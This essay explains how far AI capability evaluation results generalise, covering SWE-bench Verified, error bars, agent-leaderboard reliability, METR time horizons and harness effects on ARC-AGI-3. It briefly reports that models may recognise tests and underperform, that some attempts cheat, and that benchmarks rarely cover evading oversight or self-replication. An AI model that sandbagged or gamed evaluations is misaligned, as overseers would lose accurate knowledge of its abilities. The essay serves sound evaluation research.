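# Validity ranges for AI capability evaluations: when a test result holds for new models and deployment settings

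## What it means for an evaluation result to be valid within a range

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators give the system a set of tasks, score its attempts by fixed rules and report a number. The tasks and scoring rules together are called an evaluation suite, or benchmark. Companies run these tests before they release a model, governments run them to judge risk, and buyers look at the results when they choose a product. Most readers of a result want to know how the system will do on other tasks and for other users, or what its successor will be able to do.

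The validity range of an evaluation result is the stated set of tasks, models, test conditions, users, settings and dates for which evidence supports a particular interpretation of the result. The term is a convenient label for a subject that most of the literature discusses as external validity, predictive validity or domain of applicability.

### One score and four conclusions

One example of an evaluation result is "this model resolves 60% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified". The 60% is illustrative, and leading systems passed it in early 2025. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 GitHub issues (problem reports) from twelve open-source Python projects. OpenAI had software developers screen the set in 2024 to remove vague reports and unfair tests. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood at the time, and has to edit the code. An issue counts as resolved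 if the tests that the original repair fixed now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

Strictly, the sentence means only that one model produced passing patches for 300 of 500 issues in one harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions and runs it through a task. Readers conclude much more. Someone choosing a coding tool infers that the model would fix about 60% of similar issues elsewhere. An employer infers that it can do a developer's work. A forecaster expects the company's next model to do at least as well. A safety official worries that a model this good at code is close to a risk threshold, the level of ability at which a company has promised extra safeguards, such as those against helping with cyberattacks. The 300 passes are fairly good evidence for the conclusion about similar issues, but hardly any evidence that the model is close to a risk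 threshold.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote of psychological tests in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes this passage in support of its own framework for AI. Samuel Messick took the same view in 1989. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) summarises him as defining validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a score, so a test has no validity by itself. The same score of 60% can therefore be valid for one reader's purpose but not for another's.

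Michael Kane later gave the idea a working structure by treating the path from a performance to a conclusion as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. In the coding example, scoring leads from a patch to the verdict "resolved". Generalization leads from the 500 issues to all issues of that kind, and extrapolation leads from those issues to a developer's work. A decision then leads to an action, such as hiring fewer developers. If any of these inferences fails, the conclusion is unsupported. The scoring inference is easy to overlook. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* emphasizes that a score is evidence only about the properties that the checks examine. A patch that passes its tests may still be unreadable or duplicate code already in the project, and the 60% score doesn't measure either problem.

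Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put the argument in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. The inference depends mostly on A. A result generalizes if the test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from a single population, and are numerous enough. SWE-bench Verified may not meet the first condition, because its issues and their fixes have been public for years and a model may have trained on them. Its twelve projects are also not a random sample.

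Once evaluators have listed the assumptions, they gather evidence for and against each one and narrow the conclusion where the evidence is weak. The image-classification benchmark ImageNet is one example. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also held up on other image collections, while absolute scores fell sharply under small changes. So "model A classifies images better than model B" has a much wider validity range than "model A gets 4% of images wrong", although both rest on the same scores. The comparison has limits too, since the gains of one model over another shrank when experts gave each image every label that fitted it.

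Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim that a test result is meant to support, rather than from the test itself. They distinguish criteria, which can be observed directly, from constructs, which are abstractions such as "reasoning" that cannot. Their main example is GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high GPQA score can support the claim that a model answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences, provided the questions cover the fields and the format stays much the same. The claim that the model would do well in PhD qualifying exams requires evidence that GPQA scores predict exam scores, and Salaudeen and colleagues found no such evidence in the paper that introduced GPQA. The claim that the model has a general ability to reason requires still more evidence, including evidence that high scores do not come mainly from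 specialist knowledge and memory.

The best short version I have found is in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by some of the same researchers: what is the claim, what did the company test, and do the two match? A benchmark that doesn't support an ambitious claim can still support a more modest one, and the framework keeps it for that use.

### The kinds of validity

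Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the domain of the claim. SWE-bench Verified covers the claim "this model fixes issues in mature Python libraries" reasonably well, though close to half of its issues come from one project, the web framework Django. It is poor coverage for the claim "this model does a developer's work", because it includes no system design, no review of other people's code and no conversation with a client about what the software is for.

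Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. If the construct behind the 60% is skill at software engineering, the obvious alternative explanation is that the model memorized the published repairs. Two patterns in the scores help to decide between these explanations. Tests of the same ability should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should rank them differently (discriminant validity). The second pattern is often missing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites earlier work in which model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score. A coding score that mostly tracked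 general capability would be a poor measure of coding in particular.

In experimental design, internal validity is the degree to which the supposed cause produced the result within the evaluation. If some tests are so loose that wrong patches pass, or if the model can find a copy of the repair in the project's version history, the 60% overstates the model's skill even on these 500 issues.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for tasks, people, systems and settings other than those tested. For the coding result, the untested cases include a company's private Java code, a different harness, and a developer who writes two-line issue reports.

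Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with an observed outcome, called the criterion. An obvious criterion here is whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch, and researchers have since checked this. When the outcome is measured at about the same time as the score, as with the maintainers' verdicts on the same patches, the agreement is called concurrent validity. Predictive validity is agreement with a later outcome, such as whether teams that adopt the model ship more working software over the next six months.

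Researchers disagree about which theory of construct validity suits language models. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, a construct must exist and must cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers that too demanding, since researchers who look inside language models have so far traced mostly narrow behaviours to identifiable parts. Messick and Kane's inferential account avoids these requirements but, he argues, gives little help in working out what "reasoning" means. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, in which a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of its expected relations to other abilities and to observable tasks. For instance, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.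 If the data don't fit the expected pattern, either the benchmark or the network is wrong. The difficulty is finding a basis for the network. Freiesleben would begin with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, but he concedes that it may not fit machines. Much practical work can continue without resolving the dispute, because a score that reliably predicts an outcome is useful for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what it measures.

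### The form of a stated range

A result can fail to carry over along six dimensions. This list is provisional and no standard defines it, but it is close to the advice in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) that authors state the intended interpretation, population, test protocol and decision before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

| Dimension | What the 60% result covers | Where readers carry it |
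|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 issues from twelve public Python projects | Other languages, private code, work without tests |
| Model | One version of one model | A fine-tuned copy, the next generation |
| Test conditions | One harness, one set of instructions, a fixed budget | A better harness, more attempts, more computing power |
| Users | None; the harness passes the issue to the model | Developers who prompt, correct and sometimes give up |
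| Setting | An isolated copy of the project | A live product with reviewers and customers |
| Date | The month of the run | A year later, with new tools and more leaked answers |

Test conditions include elicitation, the effort that evaluators make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training.

A stated range has the form "under conditions C, claim Q holds with error at most e, based on evidence E." C specifies the six dimensions. Q is the interpretation of the score, and e is the largest error consistent with the evidence, usually at some confidence level. E includes the test results and whatever supports the assumptions behind the interpretation.

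For the coding example, a narrow C would be issues of the same kind from the same twelve projects, with the model version, harness, budget and month of the test, no human user and an isolated copy of the code. Q is that the model resolves 60% of such issues. If the 500 issues were a simple random sample, e would be about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.043

They are not, so the 4 points are a best case. The 4 points also account only for chance in which issues were sampled. Leaked answers and faulty tests can cause errors that a larger sample would not fix.

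Now let Q be "the model can do a developer's work". The calculation gives no e for this claim. To get one, someone would have to compare the model with developers on a fair selection of their work, and E would then consist mainly of that comparison. A claim outside its range lacks support, but it may still be true.

### Ranges in toxicology and engineering

Other fields already state ranges of this sort. Toxicologists use statistical models that predict from a molecule's structure whether it will, say, poison fish. The validation principles that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, adopted for such models in 2004 call for a defined applicability domain, the region of chemical space in which a model's predictions have a given reliability. Modellers describe each molecule by numbers called descriptors, such as its weight and how readily it dissolves in fat. A common check is the leverage of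 a new molecule:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x contains the new molecule's descriptors, and X contains those of the n molecules used to fit the model. h increases with the new molecule's distance from the bulk of those molecules. Modellers often set a warning level at 3p/n, where p is the number of fitted parameters, and treat a prediction as an extrapolation if h is above that level.

Engineers who simulate the airflow over a wing compare the simulation with wind-tunnel measurements at chosen speeds and angles. The range of speeds and angles they test is called the validation domain. At each test point, they report the difference between simulation and measurement, along with an uncertainty that combines errors in the measurement, the inputs and the numerical solution. They may use the simulation at a higher speed than any they tested, but they have to justify the extrapolation and allow for more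 error.

Like engineers and chemists, AI evaluators can name the region a result covers, attach an error to it and treat everything beyond it as extrapolation. But they have no agreed set of descriptors for placing a coding task, let alone a model, at a point in a space. They therefore can't calculate how far an issue in an unfamiliar codebase is from the tasks they tested, and have to judge whether it is similar. Engineers can also rely on physical laws that hold outside the wind tunnel, whereas AI evaluators mostly have past trends. A range for an AI result also goes out of date, because a company may replace its model within months and change the harness sooner, while a molecule such as benzene stays the same.

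### How often the support is missing

Published benchmarks usually come with much less information than a validity range would require. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences by keyword, then used a language model to narrow the 2,189 matches to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and coded how each paper defined, sampled and scored what its benchmark was meant to measure.

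Most papers (78.2%) gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for even part of their tasks. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0%, and 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. In the general form, Q is often unclear and e is missing from about five papers in six. Bean and colleagues also show that a suite can inherit an unstated limit. AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on AIME would not predict performance with larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

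The review is limited to what authors reported, and a sound benchmark can be poorly described in its paper. Most papers had one main reviewer, and on the 46 papers that were coded twice, reviewers agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The corpus ends in 2024 and omits tests that companies release without peer review, such as SWE-bench Verified.

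Coverage is the larger problem for the official who infers a risk threshold from a coding score. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched 194,955 benchmark questions to a list of capabilities drawn from the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned the reliability of their performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis probably overstates this gap, since public tests of AI research engineering, such as RE-Bench from the evaluation organisation METR, have existed since 2024. Even so, most public scores have little content validity for conclusions about those risks.

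The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the broader problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Some of the gap exists because tests don't measure what they are meant to measure, as when a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the answer by a shortcut. Some of it appears only when models are in use. In one study the report cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models.

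Benchmarks often seem to overstate how useful a system will be at work, but tests can also understate what a model can do. If a model recognises a test and underperforms on it, evaluators may remain unaware of a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues give no overall figure for the gap between test results and real-world performance. They note that companies and governments rely partly on these evaluations when they make highly consequential decisions about releasing models.

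## From the tasks in a test to the wider set of tasks

Readers of a benchmark score treat its tasks as representative of a task population, the wider set of tasks to which they want to apply the result. This inference is the easiest in Kane's chain to quantify, because statisticians know how to estimate the error from testing only a sample. But the estimate assumes that the tasks came from the population the reader has in mind, and that assumption is usually weaker than the calculation itself.

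### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), a report from the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a suite, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the suite.

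The estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be the same number, but the estimate of generalized accuracy has wider error bars. Suppose a model answers 100 questions several times each, and gets 60 right every time and 40 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 60% with no uncertainty, since another run would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is uncertain by almost 10 percentage points in either direction (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096), because another 100 questions might have included more or fewer of the kind it can't answer.

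Real models also change their answers from run to run. If a model attempts each of n independent questions k times, the variance of its average score is:

- for benchmark accuracy, σ²(within) / nk
- for generalized accuracy, σ²(between) / n + σ²(within) / nk

Here σ²(within) is the variance across runs on the same question, and σ²(between) is the variance in the model's chance of success across questions. More runs reduce the σ²(within) term, but only more questions reduce the σ²(between) term.

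Many evaluators compute error bars simply by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that this gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. It adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing between them would then know which model did better on those questions, but not which would do better on the next set.

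Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression common in other sciences. In a simple version, the log-odds that model m answers question i correctly are

log(p / (1 − p)) = a(m) + d(i)

where a(m) is the ability of the model and d(i) is how easy the question is. The regression treats the d(i) as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve. Differences between models therefore go into a, differences between questions go into d, and what remains is inconsistency on repeated runs. In tests with 22 models on three benchmarks, this approach gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy than simple averaging. It needs more assumptions, among them the shape of the curve, though evaluators can check some of them against the data.

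The split also helps in deciding what to run next. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, includes one set about simple tables ("Penguins in a Table") and another about whether arguments are logically valid ("Formal Fallacies"). Models averaged about 83% on both. Compared with the fallacies set, their results on the table set were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. An evaluator with money for extra tests would do better to write new questions for the table set, while repeated runs would help more with the fallacies set.

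### Tasks that come in clusters

The formulas above assume independent questions. The issues in SWE-bench Verified come in twelve clusters, one per project, and a model that copes well with one project's conventions will probably fix many of its issues. If ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a project, and each project supplies m issues, the variance of the average increases by a factor of

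1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose ρ is 0.05, a modest value chosen for illustration, and each project supplies about 42 issues. The factor is then about 3. The 500 issues provide as much information about other projects as 165 independent issues would, and the margin on a score of 60% rises from 4.3 to 7.5 points.

The real clusters vary widely in size. If half the issues come from Django and the rest are spread evenly over the other eleven projects, m becomes a size-weighted average of about 136, the factor is nearly 8, and the margin is about 12 points. Adding more Django issues would hardly narrow the margin.

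Even the 12-point margin applies only to projects that someone might have picked by the same process, namely popular open-source Python libraries with good tests. No sampling formula gives the error for a bank's private Java code. If an evaluator knows that a buyer's work has a different mix of tasks, reweighting the results can help, but only for kinds of task that the suite contains.

### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

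Generalizability theory extends this bookkeeping to every condition that an evaluator might have chosen differently. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests of people, where the mark for an essay depends on the pupil, the topic and the marker. The evaluator first chooses the object of measurement, such as the pupil, and then the conditions over which the comparison should hold, which the theory calls facets. Differences between objects that persist across those conditions count as signal. An advantage that depends on the topic or the marker counts as error. The generalizability coefficient is the signal's share of the total:

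Eρ² = σ²(object) / (σ²(object) + σ²(error))

The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that repeating the evaluation under other conditions of the same kind would rank the objects in much the same order.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues applied the theory to leaderboards for AI agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps to reach a goal. Their main data set has 29,923 attempts from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It covers 54 models (counting each level of reasoning effort as a separate model), 13 harnesses and 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks, on subjects from web navigation to airline customer service. Hardy and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model with a term for each benchmark, task, model and harness and for most of their combinations.

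The table gives the main variances on the log-odds scale, obtained by squaring the estimated standard deviations. It leaves out variation from harnesses that suit particular tasks or benchmarks, which cancels when all models use the same harness.

| Source of variation | Variance | Effect on a ranking of models |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 6.0 | None if all models take the same benchmarks |
| Task | 5.8 | None if all models take the same tasks |
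| Harness | 0.62 | None if all models use the same harness |
| Model | 0.61 | The signal |
| Model and benchmark | 0.27 | Error; falls with more benchmarks |
| Model and harness | 0.13 | Error; falls with more harnesses |
| Model, benchmark and harness | 0.30 | Error; falls with more of either |
| Model and task | 0.77 | Error; falls with more tasks |
| Residual | 3.29 | Error; falls with more tasks or harnesses |

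The two largest variances don't affect a ranking, since a hard task lowers every model's score, but the smaller interactions do. With 100 tasks from one benchmark and a single harness, these values give a coefficient of about 0.45. Increasing the number of tasks to 1,000 raises it only to 0.46, because adding tasks doesn't remove the effect of how well a model suits that benchmark and harness. Spreading the original 100 tasks over all nine benchmarks raises it to about 0.72. Hardy and colleagues' own projection, which propagates the uncertainty in the estimates, rises from about 0.44 to 0.75 for the same change.

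They also analysed each benchmark separately. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding unlimited similar tasks would have raised any of the model coefficients by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, the coefficient would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. So the rankings are largely reliable for a customer choosing among the listed systems for those kinds of task, but often not for a reader who wants to know which company has the better model.

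Hardy and colleagues found that absolute scores were less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined, which matters to an official whose risk threshold is a fixed number.

Each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, and most harnesses appeared on only one benchmark, so the 95% interval for the standard deviation between harnesses is wide (0.06 to 1.74). Reliability falls when the models are close in ability, even if the benchmark is good. The researchers' model estimates agreed with rankings on four other agent benchmarks better than plain average scores did (a mean rank correlation of 0.79 against 0.46). But only 6 to 20 models overlapped on each benchmark, and every interval for the difference included zero.

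The same reasoning applies when a language model grades the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that if a judge favours certain systems, only adding more judges, not more test items, reduces the bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar point about choices that an evaluator fixes for a whole test, such as the scoring method. Averaging within the test can't reduce their effect, so evaluators should vary them and report how much the result changes.

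Rerunning the whole test may add even less. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), differences between full runs explained only about 1% of the variance in results. Question difficulty and how well particular systems handled particular questions explained much more. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, presumably in part because individual answers changed between runs.

### METR's time horizon

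A percentage score on a benchmark is hard to interpret outside that benchmark. METR tries to express performance in a familiar unit, time. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer a few seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a suite of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The remaining seven were eight-hour research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench. The researchers timed professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length.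 They had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks. Each model made about eight attempts per task.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task and p is the model's chance of success. The parameter h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

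p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

In a note of January 2026 on the measure's limits, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. Its 80% horizon on the same original suite was 27 minutes. At 80%, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so

b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

At 95%, 1/p − 1 is 1/19, and the implied horizon is

289 × (1/19)^(1/0.58) ≈ 2 minutes

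Taken literally, these figures imply that a model that succeeds at half of all five-hour tasks is dependable only on tasks that take a person two minutes or less. Epoch AI, a research institute, did a similar calculation in 2025 for an earlier model with a one-hour horizon. It estimated that the model would reach 99% success only on tasks shorter than a minute, but warned that the data were too sparse to support the estimate.

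The two-minute figure is an extrapolation, even though the suite contains plenty of two-minute tasks. The parameters h and b determine the whole curve, and there is no third parameter for fitting its upper end separately to the data. The 80% horizon has the same weakness. The January note points out that when a model gets better at tasks it completes 20% of the time, its 80% horizon can fall because the whole curve becomes shallower.

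Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, sometimes failed very easy tasks. In March 2026, a METR researcher tested the effect of these failures by changing the model's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The new record was strictly better, but it lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to be shallow enough to allow for the easy failures. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

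Fitting other reasonable curves changed recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 27 minutes. If it were 54 minutes and the 50% horizon stayed the same, the formula would put the 95% horizon at about 8 minutes, more than four times the estimate based on 27 minutes.

The curve's shape is doubtful in this region. The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's larger suite of 228 tasks. For tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly increased with human time. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.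 The smooth climb from 80% success at 27 minutes to 95% at 2 minutes is also probably a product of the formula.

Measuring high reliability directly would take many more tasks. The January note estimates that a 99% horizon needs about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about three of 300 tasks, but would usually fail none in a band of 30. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

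### How precise a horizon is

METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors, who wrote the January note, had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR gets such intervals by resampling its data thousands of times, first by families of similar tasks, then by tasks within families, then by attempts, to account for the clustering described above. According to the March note, there are about 230 tasks in only about 80 families, and the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty.

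Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the larger suite take 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30, so a handful of tasks can substantially change a model's result as it approaches that ceiling. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, most recent models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it had scored high on the public RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. Horizons also depend on how METR scores attempts that cheat.

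The intervals ignore the uncertainty in the human times. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (November 2026), included this uncertainty in the horizon estimates, which widened their intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

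Across all these variations, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%. Kwa and colleagues had estimated it at 212 days for 2019 to 2025, with an interval of 171 to 249 days. Like the ImageNet rankings, the trend compares models, and it has a wider validity range than any single horizon because most of the error is common to all the models. If the suite's four-hour tasks happen to be easy for AI, every strong model gets a longer horizon and the slope barely changes.

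### Other kinds of work and other workers

The phrase "a five-hour horizon" doesn't specify a subject area, so people apply it to all work. METR's follow-up research in 2025 found fairly similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where models have to read a screen and click on it, partly because of poor perception. At that ratio, 4 hours 49 minutes would become 3 to 7 minutes. The ratio comes from earlier models, and perception may have improved since, so it is a better guide to how large the error can be than to the present gap.

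Chess would have misled people in the other direction. Epoch AI cites a calculation that chess computers already had time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time.

Even within software, length isn't always a good guide to difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance coding jobs with real prices, OpenAI found that models' success did not correlate with a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours it takes. The January note contains no explanation for this.

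Horizons also depend on whose working time METR counts. Kwa and colleagues gave three AI models five issues from METR's own code repositories. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve them as the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates fitted the curves from the main suite when task length was measured by the contractors' time, but were lower than the curves predicted when it was measured by the maintainers' time. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to between 16 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's work. Five issues are far too few to estimate the ratio reliably, but it is plausible that contractors take longer, since newcomers spend much of their time learning things that maintainers already know.

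### The dispute over messy tasks

All the tasks in the original suite are scored automatically. None involves other people or AI agents, few punish a single mistake, and in most the environment doesn't change until the model acts. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as a novel situation, a limited resource or real-time coordination. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

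For each extra point of messiness, the success rate was roughly 8% lower than the task's length alone would predict. But on tasks under an hour, success rates in both the messier and tidier halves rose by 40 percentage points over the period studied. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on messier tasks, but they say the tasks differ from real work in ways that still cast doubt on whether the trend carries over.

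Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, interprets the same data more harshly and concludes that the graph "cannot be saved". He points out that no model in the paper exceeded 30% on the messiest half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result because those tasks are the most like real work. He also criticizes how METR measured the time humans took. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its own professional network, averaged about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour. It offered bonuses for speed, but Witkin thinks most contractors still earned more by working slowly.

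METR did not comment before the essay appeared and seems to have published no direct reply. The closest thing to a reply is the position already set out in the January note, that most of the limits on individual horizons are real but the long-run rate of growth is the important result.

Longer tasks must explain much of why Witkin's figure for the messy half is only 30%. Scores on messy tasks under an hour rose by 40 points, so some model scored at least 40% on those. The figure also covers only models released up to early 2025. His objection to the human times is harder to answer. If specialists would shorten the long tasks much more than the short ones, the true trend is flatter than METR's. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to many changes, but could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would cause a related bias, and asked METR for the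 data.

The evidence supports only the claim that Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on self-contained, automatically scored software and research tasks that take a skilled outsider somewhere between two and twenty hours. The messiness data can't support the claim that it can do five hours of a developer's work, because much of that work is messier than any task in the suite. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests.

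### A newer suite

METR has since extended its tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

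Two of the new tasks test judgement directly. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably because of how models are trained. Developers can train a model by trial and error on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but that is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to show. A suite of automatically scored tasks therefore covers the kind of work at which models improve fastest. METR's researchers had to judge the proposed evaluations themselves, which is slow and expensive, so estimates for work that requires judgement will probably rest on few tasks and have wide error bars.

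## How test conditions limit what a score shows

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same set of puzzle games. The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that gives players no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran the model in both harnesses. Because the tasks were identical, an unrepresentative sample of tasks can't explain the gap.

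ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares results from two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and replaces long stretches of the conversation with summaries (compaction). The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less than the Standard run, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

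OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to keep working out each game from scratch. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model generates). OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the settings it recommends for testing models, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

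Astra's 62.7% can be used to compare it with other companies' models, because ARC Prize gives every model the same plain interface. The 99.9% supports the claim that Astra can master games of this kind when it has the memory features that OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the site's own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixed the two harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Neither of Astra's scores shows that it matches human intelligence in general. ARC Prize does not claim that it does, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

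A score applies to a model together with the harness, tools, computing budget and scoring rule used in the test. This is why Hardy and colleagues could rank complete systems much more reliably than models.

### What a failure leaves open

Sol's 7.8% showed only that the model rarely learned unfamiliar games in that harness, not that it couldn't learn them. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states the general rule that test results can put a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. Its example is a test of exploiting buffer overflows, programming flaws that let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original test. Another team then built a better harness, called Project Naptime, and the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when it had several.

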